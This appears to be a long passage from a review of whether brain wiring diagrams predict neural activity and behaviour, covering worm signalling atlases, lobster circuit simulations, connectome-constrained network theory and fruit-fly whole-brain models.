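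A search across the whole data set found 53 pairs of neurons that were functionally connected in normal worms and reliably unconnected in the mutants, or 4 per cent of the 1,310 functional connections. This is probably an underestimate, because the search misses pairs that communicate by both synapses and peptides. Signals within these pairs travelled about as fast as those within other pairs, some in less than a second. Neuropeptides here acted much like ordinary transmitters, as well as in the role biologists usually give them of slowly adjusting how excitable neurons are. Randi and colleagues caution that diffusion works well in an animal as small as the worm, and that larger brains may limit how fast, strongly and far peptides can act in this way.

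Zanichelli and colleagues attribute the gap between anatomy and measured signal flow to extrasynaptic signalling. The *unc-31* mutants support this only in part, because their responses fit the anatomical model better than those of normal worms but still fit it poorly. Most of the error must therefore have another source, unless the worm has a lot of extrasynaptic signalling that doesn't depend on *unc-31*.

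Other researchers have tried to map these chemical links directly. *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Bentley, Branicky and colleagues, 2016) used gene expression to chart likely monoamine links and some of the neuropeptide ones. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues, 2023) mapped the neuropeptide links much more fully by matching neurons that make a peptide with neurons that make a receptor for it. The resulting network is so dense that neurons have, on average, more neuropeptide links than synaptic ones.

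A map of this kind shows which neurons could signal to which others, and many of the links may be inactive most of the time. The map has had some success with AVD, a pair of neurons involved in backward movement. AVD is among the best-connected cells in the peptide network, and the map predicted that it responds to its own peptides. In the Princeton experiments, stimulating the right-hand AVD neuron activated the left-hand one. Three of the four connectomes show no wired link between the two, and the response disappeared in the mutants.

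### Predicting spontaneous activity

Randi and colleagues also asked whether their atlas could predict what the worm's neurons do when nobody stimulates them. From each response they had calculated a kernel, a curve k that turns the activity of the stimulated neuron j into that of the responding neuron i:

ΔF_i(t) = (k_ij ∗ ΔF_j)(t)

The star stands for convolution, so the response at any moment is a weighted sum of the other neuron's recent activity, with the kernel giving the weight for each delay. The team drove some neurons in a simulation and applied the kernels to predict how strongly the activity of each pair should be correlated. They compared these predictions with recordings from an immobilised worm that lacked the light-sensitive proteins.

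Raw synapse counts predicted the correlations poorly, and the anatomical model did somewhat better. The kernels did best, especially when the simulation drove a particular set of six neurons. The team chose those six because they gave the best match, which inflates the result a little, but it chose which neurons to drive in the anatomical model the same way.

The paper suggests two reasons for the kernels' advantage. The kernels contain measured strengths, signs and delays, whereas the anatomical model assumes these values, and the kernels also include extrasynaptic signals. Both reasons are plausible, but the comparison does not distinguish between them. The kernels would also have done better if every signal in the worm travelled along wires and the anatomical model merely had the wrong constants.

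### Comparing the two networks

In *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network*, Dvali, Seguin and colleagues (2024) compared the connectome and the atlas as whole networks, without running a simulation. An algorithm sorted the 188 head neurons into communities whose members connect to the rest of the network in similar ways. It found 20 communities in the wiring and 6 in the signalling. The two groupings scored 0.105 for similarity, on a scale where 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match.

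The main exception was the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ. It forms its own community in both networks, probably because only two synaptic connections link it to the rest of the nervous system.

The best-connected neurons also differ between the wiring and signalling networks. Only one pair, AVEL and AVER, belongs to the group of densely interlinked hubs in both, and a neuron's number of wired partners correlates only weakly with its number of functional partners (r = 0.22). Connections in the wiring run mostly from sensory neurons through interneurons to motor neurons, but the signalling network shows no clear preference for that direction.

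Uneven sampling accounts for some of this. Neurons that the Princeton team observed more often tended to have more functional connections (r = 0.71), but Dvali and colleagues found that uneven sampling could not fully explain which neurons were hubs.

The connectome lists direct links between neurons, while the atlas records the combined effect of all routes. If A excites B and B excites C, the connectome has two links, but the atlas may well show three, because A also affects C through B. The two would therefore differ even in a worm whose wiring determined every signal. The mismatch is a good reason not to estimate a neuron's influence by counting its synapses in a wiring diagram, but it doesn't show that a model following signals through the wiring must fail.

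### Fitting the connection strengths

Leifer's laboratory built such a model and described it in *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, a preprint that it posted in November 2024. In simplified form, the activity x of all the neurons changes from one moment to the next by

x(t+1) = W · x(t) + stimulus + noise

The entry W_ij is the strength with which neuron j affects neuron i. It must be zero wherever the connectome shows no synapse, and the remaining entries are free parameters set by fitting. By the generous count that Dvali and colleagues use, 3,250 of the 35,156 possible pairs in the head are wired, so about nine-tenths of the weights must be zero. Neurons without a synapse between them can still affect each other through other neurons, because the influence of a stimulus after two steps is W · W, after three steps W · W · W, and so on.

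The team fitted the model to recordings from some of the stimulated worms and then predicted the responses in others. For individual neurons, the model's predictions correlated with the measured responses 92 per cent as strongly as responses in one group of worms correlated with those in another. This is a high score, but the correlation itself could still be modest. If the two groups correlated at 0.5, for instance, the model would reach 0.46. The test worms were new to the model, but mostly the same neurons had been stimulated in the worms used for fitting, so the test is weaker evidence of how well the model would predict the effects of a new kind of intervention.

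The more important result is that the model performed much worse when its connections were shuffled but their number stayed the same, a test that was missing for BAAIWorm. The model's success therefore depended on the worm's particular wiring, not just on having thousands of adjustable weights. Adding connections absent from the connectome did not improve the predictions. Leifer told The Transmitter that "most signaling is happening along the wires."

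This conclusion may be too strong. Most neurons are only two or three steps apart, so a fitted model can often account for a peptide signal by strengthening a wired path between the same two cells. Hannes Buelow, a neuroscientist who did not take part, told the magazine that no one can tell from the model where the causality comes from, and suggested checking it against a circuit that biologists already understand. The model could also be checked against the *unc-31* mutants. If it has wrongly assigned peptide signals to wires, it should predict responses that the mutants don't have. Matthew Creamer, who worked on the model, accepts that extrasynaptic signals may be very important for individual connections even if they account for a small share of the total.

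Other fitted models also benefit from the real wiring, though on easier tests. Mi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Connectome-Constrained Latent Variable Models of Whole-Brain Neural Activity*, fitted a simulation of the whole nervous system to calcium recordings while hiding some neurons. With the connectome as a constraint, the simulation predicted the hidden neurons' activity significantly better than models without one. Kinger, Bertram and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores*, inferred directed connections from recordings alone, and these matched independent connectomes better than connections inferred by earlier methods. Neither study tested predictions of what happens when someone stimulates a neuron.

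Megan Morrison and Lai-Sang Young's premotor model of December 2025 goes only a short way towards that. In *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, they simulate 15 interneurons and feed them the recorded activity of 112 other neurons. They took the gap-junction strengths and the locations of the chemical synapses from the connectome, but fitted the chemical synapses' strengths and signs to 22 whole-brain recordings. The model switches between forward and reversal states in much the same irregular way as real worms. However, the 15 simulated neurons do not affect the other 112, so the model cannot show how a stimulus spreads through the head. It can be compared with the atlas only on the responses of those 15 neurons, which cover at most 1,890 pairs.

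### Generic parameters and learned ones

These experiments count heavily against the strongest form of structural sufficiency, the claim that wiring and generic constants are enough. The anatomical model also used gene expression to set whether each synapse excites or inhibits, and it still could not predict how strongly one neuron would respond to another. Kim and colleagues' modWorm, which crawls with synapse strengths set in a similar way, may therefore produce roughly the right movement while sending the wrong signals between many pairs of neurons. Different constants might work better, but the connectome doesn't determine which ones to use.

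The worm's wiring, combined with molecular detail, might still predict how signals travel. Nobody has yet measured the receptors and ion channels throughout a worm's brain, converted those measurements into connection strengths and time constants, and compared the predictions with the atlas. The fitted model's success isn't evidence that this would work, because its connection strengths came from stimulating living worms.

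It does support the weak reading of the claim about recordings, in which the living brains can belong to other animals, because the model predicted responses in worms whose data were not used to fit it. But such transfer is unusually easy in *C. elegans*, where every neuron has a name and a counterpart in every other worm, so a weight fitted for the neuron AVER in one animal applies to AVER in the next. Most neurons in a mouse or human cortex have no such counterpart, so a model of those brains would have to learn rules for types of cell instead. The fitted weights are also averages across animals and over time. *Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems (dLDS) models reveal instantaneous, context-dependent dynamic connectivity* notes that worms can learn within a single minute-long trial, which makes averaged weights a poor guide to how their behaviour changes from one minute to the next.

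## Why can one wiring diagram produce different activity?

The same connections are compatible with many patterns of activity, as the two Princeton models of the worm illustrate. This can be true even of a single neuron.

### A neuron that excites itself

Suppose a neuron has one synapse, which connects it to itself. In a simple linear model, its activity r changes according to

τ · dr/dt = −r + g · w · r

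Here w is the strength of the synapse. The gain g measures how strongly the neuron responds to a given input, and a connectome does not record it. The first term on the right is a leak, as in the fly model, and the second is the neuron's excitation of itself. The solution is an exponential with time constant T:

r(t) = r(0) · e^(−t/T),  T = τ/(1 − g · w)

With w = 1 and τ = 20 milliseconds, three values of the gain give three kinds of behaviour.

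| Gain g | What happens to a brief burst of activity | Activity left after 200 ms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Decays with a time constant of 40 ms | 0.7 per cent |
| 0.9 | Decays with a time constant of 200 ms | 37 per cent |
| 1.1 | Grows by a factor of 2.7 every 200 ms | 272 per cent |

An electron microscope would show the same synapse in all three cases.

The gain matters so much because the synapse is part of a loop. If the synapse led to a second neuron instead, a 10 per cent error in the gain would cause a 10 per cent error in the signal passed on. With the loop, a steady input I drives the activity towards I/(1 − g · w). Raising g · w from 0.5 to 0.55 increases the response by 11 per cent, but raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the response tenfold.

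### Networks with many loops

In a linear network, activity is a sum of patterns across the neurons, and each pattern grows or decays independently. Each pattern has its own feedback factor λ, which replaces g · w, so its time constant is τ/(1 − λ). The factor λ is an eigenvalue of the matrix of connection strengths after the gains have been multiplied in. Changing the gains therefore changes how long each pattern lasts and whether it oscillates.

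Non-linear networks can change more drastically. *Network reconstruction may not mean dynamics prediction* (2024) describes a standard example, a large random network in which a single number, the gain, scales the effect of every connection. Below a gain of about 1, the network always settles into the same steady state. Above it, the activity becomes chaotic. Near the transition, a network of limited size can also fall into repeating cycles.

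Modellers who start from a real connectome have to choose this scale themselves. Therianos (2026), in *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome*, simulated 2,825 neurons of the fruit fly larva. The largest feedback factor in the raw table of connections was 296.6, and Therianos scaled all the connections down until this factor was 0.99, just short of instability. That is a reasonable choice for studying the wiring, but the connectome gives no evidence that a living larva operates at that value.

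Some circuits are much less sensitive to their parameters. According to *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026), a spiking model of part of the fly's internal compass reproduced the heading signal over a wide range of parameters. The adult fly model was also fairly robust to weaker synapses. So researchers should measure how much activity can vary with the same wiring in each circuit.

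### Twenty million versions of a lobster circuit

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) studied this question in the stomatogastric ganglion, a small cluster of neurons that controls the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. One circuit there produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of neurons fire bursts in a fixed order, about once every 1.5 seconds. Biologists already knew how these neurons connect.

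The model had three neurons, one for each group, and seven inhibitory synapses. The team picked five versions of the pacemaker neuron, five of the second neuron and six of the third from an existing library. The versions differed in the strengths of their ion channels, but each behaved plausibly in isolation. Each synapse could take one of five or six strengths, from zero to strong enough to dominate the receiving cell. That makes 150 combinations of neurons and 135,000 of synapses, and the team simulated all 20,250,000 resulting circuits.

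About 20 per cent of the simulated circuits (4,047,375) fired in the correct order. To find those with a fully normal rhythm, Prinz and colleagues compared 15 features, such as burst length and the gaps between bursts, with recordings from 99 lobsters. In 452,516 circuits, or 2.2 per cent of the total, every feature fell within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average.

These successful circuits varied widely. They included all 150 combinations of neurons, and six of the seven synapses covered the entire range of strengths, including zero, which is equivalent to removing the synapse. In one pair with nearly identical rhythms, every channel and synapse strength that the team compared differed by at least a factor of three. Even among circuits that met a stricter standard, agreeing to within 10 per cent on all 15 features, most synapses spanned the full range.

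The rhythm did constrain some of the parameters. The synapse from the second neuron to the third was almost always weak, as it is in the living animal, and fast and slow rhythms needed different pacemakers.

### Two kinds of ambiguity

The lobster simulations illustrate two facts that are easy to confuse: different parameters can produce the same activity, and the same wiring can produce different activity.

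Different parameters can give the same activity, which is mostly a problem for inference. In the self-exciting neuron, only the product g · w affects the activity, so no recording of the activity can distinguish a gain of 0.9 with a synapse of strength 1 from a gain of 0.45 with a synapse of strength 2. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* explains that this happens in general because a circuit has many more adjustable quantities than its output has independent features, so many settings must produce the same output. This is partly good news for someone building an emulation, because the parameters may not all have to be exact.

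The parameters matter as well as the wiring, since almost 98 per cent of the simulated circuits failed to produce a normal rhythm. Their values can vary widely only if a change in one compensates for a change in another. This is a reason not to build a model from measurements averaged over several animals. According to *Visualization of currents in neural models with similar behavior*, a model of the average is not sufficient when individuals vary this much.

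The same wiring can produce different activity, which counts against structural sufficiency for wiring alone. Prinz and colleagues describe five circuits whose synapses are identical in location and strength, and which differ only in their neurons. One produces a normal sequence of bursts. In another, two neurons are silent while the third fires continuously, and in the others the bursts are irregular, come in the wrong order or skip every other cycle. Most connectomes would provide even less information than was held fixed here, because they record the number of synapses but not their measured strength.

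Larger models have the same ambiguity. In *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, Liu (2026) points to a set of models of the fly's visual system that were trained on the same task with the same connectome. Two groups of these models performed the task almost equally well, with average errors of 5.297 and 5.316. But one type of neuron preferred opposite directions of motion in the two groups, so at most one group can match the fly.

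Researchers disagree more about how much real animals vary. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues used their own experiments and models to question whether evolution builds circuits from such disparate parameters. The simulations can't settle this, because they show which circuits would work, not which ones exist. Prinz and colleagues also acknowledge that a real circuit has to keep working as neuromodulators change its neurons and synapses, which might rule out many of their solutions. However, *Visualization of currents in neural models with similar behavior* cites measurements in which components of the same identified neuron differed two- to sixfold between animals. That is far less than the simulated range, but more than enough to matter in a loop near instability.

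The missing neuron properties may matter more than the synapses. Fournier, Alonso and Marder (2025), in *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic*, built 100 models of the pyloric circuit with similar rhythms. They randomly changed either the 27 channel strengths inside the neurons or the seven synaptic strengths, and counted how often the rhythm survived. All 100 models were more sensitive to changes in channel strengths. The comparison is a little uneven because more channel strengths than synaptic strengths were changed. But when the team varied only two quantities at a time in two of the models, the rhythm survived over 62 to 94 per cent of the tested range for synapses and 49 to 61 per cent for channels.

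Fournier and colleagues expect similar results in other rhythmic circuits and are less sure about the cortex. The pyloric synapses are all inhibitory, and each further increase in an inhibitory synapse's strength has less effect. A circuit dominated by excitation might depend more on its synapses.

### Predicting the neurons that nobody recorded

If wiring isn't enough, researchers can add recordings of activity. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied how many neurons they would need to record. They used a teacher-student design, in which one simulated network, the teacher, stands in for the brain. A second network, the student, has the teacher's exact connections but not the properties of its neurons. In a typical network of this kind, the input x to neuron i follows

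τ · dx_i/dt = −x_i + Σ_j W_ij · φ(g_j · x_j + b_j)

The function φ converts input into firing. The student is given the connection strengths W and has to learn each neuron's gain g and its bias b, which sets how active the neuron is without input. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar adjusted the student until it reproduced the activity of a sample of the teacher's neurons, then checked whether it also predicted the activity of the rest. Two of their teachers were based on real connectomes, one of the circuits that drive movement in the fly larva and the other of the adult fly's compass.

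Recording a small sample of neurons was enough to predict the activity of the rest well above chance. The minimum sample size depended on the dimension of the activity, not on the number of neurons in the network. A student model that was not given the connections failed to predict the unrecorded neurons.

The dimension of activity is roughly the number of independent patterns needed to describe it. If 1,000 neurons all rise and fall together, the activity has one dimension. An idealised example suggests why this number matters. Suppose every neuron's input is a mixture of two signals, P and Q, and the connectome gives the proportions:

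- neuron A receives P + Q,
- neuron B receives P − Q,
- neuron C receives 3P + Q.

C's input is then always twice A's input plus B's. Researchers who record the inputs to A and B can therefore calculate the input to C and to every other neuron, however large the network is. With 50 signals, they would need at least 50 recordings. Without the connectome, they wouldn't know C's proportions, so they couldn't calculate its input from A's and B's.

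Which neurons are recorded also matters. Once A has been recorded, recording a neuron that receives 2P + 2Q adds nothing. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's theory estimates which neurons would improve the predictions most, which could help experimenters who can record only a few. The example leaves out C's own gain and bias, which also affect its firing. The student has to infer them from their effects on the rest of the network.

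### How many recordings would a connectome save?

On an optimistic reading of the theory, a connectome plus a few recordings is nearly as good as recording everything, but the theory assumes several things that experimenters don't have. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap Between Artificial and Cortical* gives the optimistic reading, summarising the theory as showing that recordings from a small subset of neurons can pick out one of the many solutions a wiring diagram allows. Some evidence from living animals supports this, since the connectome helped Mi and colleagues predict the activity of worm neurons that they had hidden from their model.

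The student is given the exact strength and sign of every connection, but modellers of a real brain have to estimate both. Kyllmann and Keesey add that strength probably does not rise in proportion to the number of synapses. Fly connectomes also omit gap junctions and therefore "a lot of parallel pathways", as Eve Marder, one of the researchers behind the lobster simulations, told The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*. The student follows the same equations as its teacher, whereas nobody knows the right equations for a real neuron. Each of these errors would make the student's predictions worse, and recordings would have to compensate for them.

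The number of dimensions is also uncertain. Recorded activity usually has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons, but this may be partly because the recordings are short. *Random neural networks match observed dimensionality of neural population recordings* (2026) finds that recordings of the usual length would give a low number for a wide range of networks. The dimension of a network's average activity also grows with the number of situations sampled. A sample of neurons that is large enough while a mouse runs on a wheel may be too small once the mouse also fights, mates and explores. An emulation has to work in all of these situations, so a connectome might greatly reduce the number of neurons to record in each situation, but not the number of situations.

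The recordings and the connectome in the theory also come from the same network. For an animal, that means recording its neural activity before mapping its brain. If the result held for people, the strong reading of the claim about recordings would be less discouraging, because researchers would have to record only a sample of a person's neurons. The result would not help with a brain that nobody had recorded before death, unless parameters learned from other brains could replace the missing ones.

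Finally, a model can match recorded activity and still be wrong about the effect of an intervention. Suppose the self-exciting neuron's τ and gain are both unknown. A decay time of 200 milliseconds could mean τ = 20 milliseconds and a gain of 0.9, or τ = 100 milliseconds and a gain of 0.5. The activity would decay identically in both cases, but injecting a known steady current would distinguish them, because the response would level off five times higher with the higher gain.

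Larger models have the same problem. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* reports that generic networks fitted to recordings poorly predicted the effects of optogenetic stimulation that was not in the data used to fit them. Some biological constraints, such as separate excitatory and inhibitory neurons, improved the predictions.

Low-dimensional activity makes this worse, because we learn little from observing a network in only a few activity patterns about how it would behave in others. *Recovering Sparse Neural Connectivity from Partial Measurements* (Simeon, 2026) showed this for the reverse task, inferring the connections of small simulated networks from their activity. In networks of 12 neurons with at least two-thirds of them recorded, the error without stimulation was above 4, worse than the 0.54 expected from guessing. Moderate random stimulation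 reduced the error to about 0.03. Very strong stimulation made the estimates worse again, because the noise overwhelmed the signal.

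## How much of a fly's behaviour follows from its wiring?

The best evidence that a model can predict much of an animal's behaviour from wiring comes from the fruit fly, *Drosophila melanogaster*. Researchers have correctly predicted which neurons make a fly extend its feeding tube or clean its antennae, using the adult connectome and the same constants for every neuron. Similar models do much worse on smell and steering. Some comparisons between real and shuffled wiring also depend on the values modellers chose for properties that a connectome leaves out.

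### Feeding and grooming

In Shiu and colleagues' whole-brain model, every neuron stays silent until it receives input. To run an experiment, the team makes chosen sensory neurons fire at a set rate and records which other neurons respond.

A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the proboscis's largest segment, the rostrum. When the team activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, 45 neurons responded at the lowest stimulation rate and 455 at the highest. They then stimulated each of the 200 most active neurons alone to see whether it could activate MN9, and silenced each in turn to see whether MN9's response to sugar depended on it. In the model, 47 of these neurons could activate MN9 on their own, and MN9's response to sugar also depended on 14 of those 47.

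Earlier experiments had identified ten types of neuron in this circuit. In the model, all ten responded to sugar, and eight drove MN9 as they do in the fly. Living flies need five of the ten to start feeding on sugar, and the model identified three of those.

For a less selective test, the team used light to activate 106 cell types from the fly's feeding region, one type at a time. Fourteen of them made the fly lift its rostrum. The model had correctly predicted ten of these and missed four, and it wrongly predicted one other type. Its overall accuracy of 95 per cent is less impressive than it sounds, because predicting "no" for every type would be right 87 per cent of the time. But its 11 positive predictions were much better than chance, since 11 types picked at random would include only one or two of the 14 on average.

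Some predictions were surprising. Ir94e taste neurons respond to low concentrations of salt, and researchers had suggested that their activity attracts flies. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding but, unlike bitter-sensing neurons, could not block the response to strong sugar. Experiments in living flies confirmed both predictions.

In the fly's grooming circuit, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antenna connect to the same neuron, aBN1, with 103 and 78 synapses respectively. The simulation predicted that only the first group would strongly activate aBN1, and calcium imaging confirmed this. Synapse counts alone might have suggested that both groups would activate it. In the simulation, three inhibitory neurons cancel the second group's signal, but nobody had checked this explanation in a fly.

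Of the 164 predictions the team could test, 91 per cent agreed with experiment. Excluding the screen of 106 cell types, the figure was 84 per cent. When the team shuffled the connection strengths, sugar activated MN9 in only 1 of 100 simulations.

The failures have plausible causes. Activating a neuron type called Phantom makes a living fly extend its proboscis, but has no such effect in the model. Phantom inhibits a second neuron, which inhibits a third that drives feeding. In a fly, Phantom may work by quieting the second neuron, but in the model that neuron is already silent. Another type, Usnea, matters for feeding in flies but not in the model. Disabling a gene that Usnea needs to process neuropeptides had the same effect as silencing the neuron, which suggests that Usnea signals with neuropeptides, which the model omits. The results also depend on the assumption that glutamate is inhibitory.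 If it is excitatory instead, bitter tastes no longer suppress feeding in the model, and the screen's false alarm rate rises from 1 to 16 per cent.

### Training the missing numbers

Most of these tests measure only whether a neuron fires. Detecting motion is harder, because a circuit has to compare signals from different places at slightly different times. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) modelled 45,669 neurons of 64 types in the part of the brain that detects motion. The connectome supplied the connections and relative synapse counts, and gene-expression data showed whether each connection excites or inhibits. That left 734 unknown numbers: a time constant and a resting voltage for each cell type, and a strength per synapse for each pair of connected types.

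The team set these numbers by training the network on film clips to estimate how each part of the image was moving. A small second network decoded this estimate from the first network's activity. It received only one instant of activity at a time, so it could not detect motion by itself. The training used no recordings from flies.

The team trained 50 versions and compared the ten best with the results of 26 experimental studies. Taken together, the ten versions correctly predicted whether each of 32 cell types prefers light or dark. They also predicted that the fly's known motion detectors, T4 and T5, respond selectively to the direction of movement and that the neurons that send them signals do not.

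The team then removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. With random values in place of the trained ones, the model still predicted neurons' preferences for light or dark accurately, but not their preferences for direction. It did about as badly when the team trained it but treated all excitatory neurons as one type and all inhibitory neurons as another. Even in this very regular part of the brain, wiring and generic constants were not enough to explain motion detection.

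Lappalainen and colleagues used knowledge of what the circuit is for instead of recordings. Sandberg and Bostrom hoped that the builders of an emulation would not need such knowledge, and for many brain regions nobody could define a suitable training task. Training on a task also leaves some ambiguity, because the team's models split into groups with opposite preferred directions. A single measurement helped a great deal. When the team kept only the models in which one T4 subtype had the correct preferred direction, two of the cell types that feed it had the correct preferences too.

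Currier and Clandinin (2025), in *Infrequent strong connections constrain connectomic predictions of neuronal function*, tested connectome-based predictions more systematically by measuring the visual responses of 91 fly cell types. The predictions were accurate for some properties, such as the line or edge orientation a cell prefers, but surprisingly poor for others, such as the size of the area in the visual field that a cell responds to. Strong connections had a disproportionately large influence on the receiving cell, so models that count every synapse equally may give too much weight to weak connections.

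### An untrained nervous system in a simulated body

The connectome that Shiu and colleagues used omits the ventral nerve cord, which is the fly's counterpart of the spinal cord and contains the motor neurons for the legs. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (October 2026), Minnick and colleagues used a newer connectome, from another female fly, that includes both the brain and the cord. Their model has 172,433 neurons and 35.7 million synapses. They kept all of Shiu and colleagues' constants and did no training.

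They first tested 15 pathways whose role in the fly is known, using criteria set in advance. Each test had a rewired control, in which every neuron kept its number of connections and its sign (excitatory or inhibitory) but was connected to random partners. To pass, a pathway had to produce the expected effect, and that effect had to shrink by at least half in the control.

| Result | Pathways |
|---|---|
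| Passed (7) | Sugar driving MN9; bitter suppressing it; looming-sensitive neurons exciting the escape neuron (two tests); two types of steering neuron; one type of grooming neuron |
| Worked only with an addition, had the wrong sign, or could not be scored (4) | Escape neuron to jump muscle; a third steering neuron; commands for walking forwards and backwards |
| Failed (4) | Sugar taste on the legs; one looming pathway under weak stimulation; two other visual pathways |

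The simulation passed some tests only narrowly. When the sugar-sensing neurons fired 200 times a second, MN9 fired only 1.9 times a second. At 100, MN9 did not fire at all, although Shiu and colleagues had fitted their model to respond strongly at that rate. The fitted strength per synapse apparently does not transfer well from one connectome to another. The two types of steering neuron passed because they raised activity in the leg motor neurons on the stimulated side, but in the simulated body this turns the fly away from that side, whereas a living fly turns towards it.

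Pathways that supplied at least 2 per cent of an identified neuron's input synapses worked at some level of stimulation, and those that supplied 0.03 per cent or less did not. These figures are a useful guide to where anatomy may suffice, though the boundary depends on the model's synaptic strength and firing threshold.

In the simulation, the giant fibre, an escape neuron, did not activate its jump motor neuron because the two communicate partly through gap junctions, which the model lacked. The 13 chemical synapses between them in the connectome make up only 0.5 per cent of the motor neuron's input. When Minnick and colleagues added a connection by hand, equivalent to 104 synapses on each side, the motor neuron responded.

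The silent baseline that caused the failure with Phantom also affected other pathways. A steering neuron can turn a fly by reducing activity on one side of the body, but it cannot reduce activity that is already zero. When the team added random background input to every neuron at 2 spikes a second, some steering neurons acted in the right direction, but the sugar response became too weak to pass its test.

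### What the navigation result shows

Minnick and colleagues next connected the network to NeuroMechFly, a physics simulation of a fly's body. Twenty simulated flies, differing only in their random input and starting conditions, searched nine arenas containing 32 odour sources, most of them among walls. They reached 95 per cent of the sources with the real wiring and 18 per cent with rewired networks, while a random walk at the same speed reached 7 per cent. The flies also needed sensory feedback. When the team replayed recorded leg commands from a slightly rotated starting position, the body reached 2 per cent of the sources.

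The gap between 95 and 18 per cent is large, but the team wrote the steering rule by hand rather than deriving it from the connectome. The rule compares the odour on the two sides of the head and turns the body towards the side where it is stronger, or away from it. The network supplies only a number called the valence, which comes from the mushroom body, a brain region important for learning about smells. The valence is the activity of the output neurons that favour approach minus that of the output neurons that favour avoidance.

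In a smaller arena with three sources, the team fixed the valence near its usual value. Flies with rewired networks reached 2.55 sources on average, and flies with no working mushroom body reached all three. The experiment therefore shows that the real wiring produces a strong approach signal and that random wiring usually does not. It is much weaker evidence that the real wiring enables a fly to find an odour.

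The model produced the approach signal without a realistic sense of smell. In a living fly, an odour activates 5 to 10 per cent of the Kenyon cells, the mushroom body neurons that encode smells. In the model, two quite different odours each activated 68 per cent of them, and the most active cells were almost the same for both. The activity also continued after the odour had gone.

The cause was a loop between two kinds of neuron in the antennal lobe, where smell signals enter the brain. One kind, excitatory local neurons, works largely through electrical synapses in the fly, but the model treats all their chemical synapses as full-strength excitation. When Minnick and colleagues reduced these neurons' output to 0.15 of its original strength, the share of active Kenyon cells fell to about 6 per cent. They chose 0.15 by a rule set in advance, but the rule's target came from recordings of living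 flies.

An error in how the model treated the APL neurons contributed to the problem. These neurons normally keep Kenyon cell activity sparse by inhibiting the cells. Software had wrongly predicted that they release acetylcholine, so in the model they excited the cells instead. Making them inhibitory lowered the share of active Kenyon cells only to 42 per cent.

The odour code mattered once the simulated flies had to learn. The team let a punishment signal weaken the synapses from active Kenyon cells to some of the output neurons. In the uncorrected network, the Kenyon cells were always active, so flies learned to avoid an odour whether or not it had been present during the punishment. With the 0.15 scaling, all 20 flies punished without the odour still approached it, and none of the 20 punished in its presence did.

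*Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model* (Asis, 2026) reports the same problem with the connectome that Shiu and colleagues had used. Different odours produced the same response until Asis made 44 excitatory local neurons inhibitory. That left too few Kenyon cells active, so Asis also multiplied the strength of their input by eight. With both changes, the model learned to avoid a particular odour. The problem appears in maps of two different flies, so it is more likely to come from the way these models treat local neurons than from errors in one map.

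### Is the comparison with shuffled wiring fair?

Liu (November 2026) examined a problem with the rewired controls. Modellers often adjust the unmeasured parameters until the real wiring works, then use the same values for the shuffled wiring. The shuffled network may perform worse only because nobody tuned the parameters for it.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model has one unmeasured number, its gain, and two possible values:

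| | Score at gain 1 | Score at gain 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Real wiring | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Shuffled wiring | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Liu distinguishes three protocols, and each gives a different answer here.

- **P1** tunes the model until the real wiring works and gives both wirings those values. Both get gain 1, and the real wiring wins by 0.4.
- **P2** tunes each wiring separately. The best scores are 0.9 and 0.8, so the real wiring wins by 0.1.
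- **P3** also tunes each wiring separately, but only within the range that independent measurements allow. If recordings show that the gain is 2, the shuffled wiring wins by 0.3.

P1 is biased even when the wiring makes no difference. By keeping only the settings at which the "real" model scores well, a modeller also keeps some of its lucky results. For two sets of normally distributed scores with the same spread σ and a correlation ρ, Liu shows that the average false advantage is

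bias = σ · (1 − ρ) · λ

where λ grows as fewer settings pass. With σ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the bias is 0.04 if half the settings pass and 0.09 if one in ten does. Liu also compared pairs of shuffled networks after labelling one of each pair "real". Under P1, the labelled network had an average advantage in all six types of comparison, ranging from 0.015 to 0.18.

### Claims that survive, and one that reverses

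The fly's internal compass is the clearest example of a function that depends on specific wiring. Its neurons form a ring in which a bump of activity marks the fly's heading and persists in darkness. Liu simulated 155 of these neurons with 400 combinations of values for the unmeasured quantities. The real wiring held a bump in 42 per cent of the combinations, while thoroughly rewired networks held one in none. When Liu tuned each wiring separately, the real circuit scored 0.88 for remembering a heading, where 1 is perfect, and the rewired ones scored below 0.29.

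Liu varied only a few quantities, each shared by many neurons. Yad and Nabila (2026), in *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome*, trained a separate gain for each neuron and found that shuffled wiring could then also hold a heading, though not on a ring. Their trained networks were fragile, and changing all the connection strengths by 1 per cent in the most damaging way raised the typical error from 3 to 21 degrees. The real wiring seems to make a compass easy to obtain, but shuffled wiring can also produce one with enough tuning.

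A result about dopamine in the mushroom body also survives. Separate groups of dopamine neurons signal reward and punishment, and they reach different output neurons. Mixing up their connections made a simulated mushroom body worse at remembering which odours were good or bad, by 0.22 under P1 and P3 and by 0.40 under P2.

The result that reverses is the one for the connections from Kenyon cells to output neurons. The real connections did better than a shuffle that mixed the Kenyon cell subtypes by 0.09 under both P1 and P2, but did worse by 0.09 under P3. The outcome depends on the share of active Kenyon cells in the model that belong to the α′β′ subtype, which is unmeasured. The real wiring learns well only when this share is low, so tuning the model until it learns selects low values. But α′β′ cells are the most excitable subtype, and recordings imply a share of about 44 per cent.

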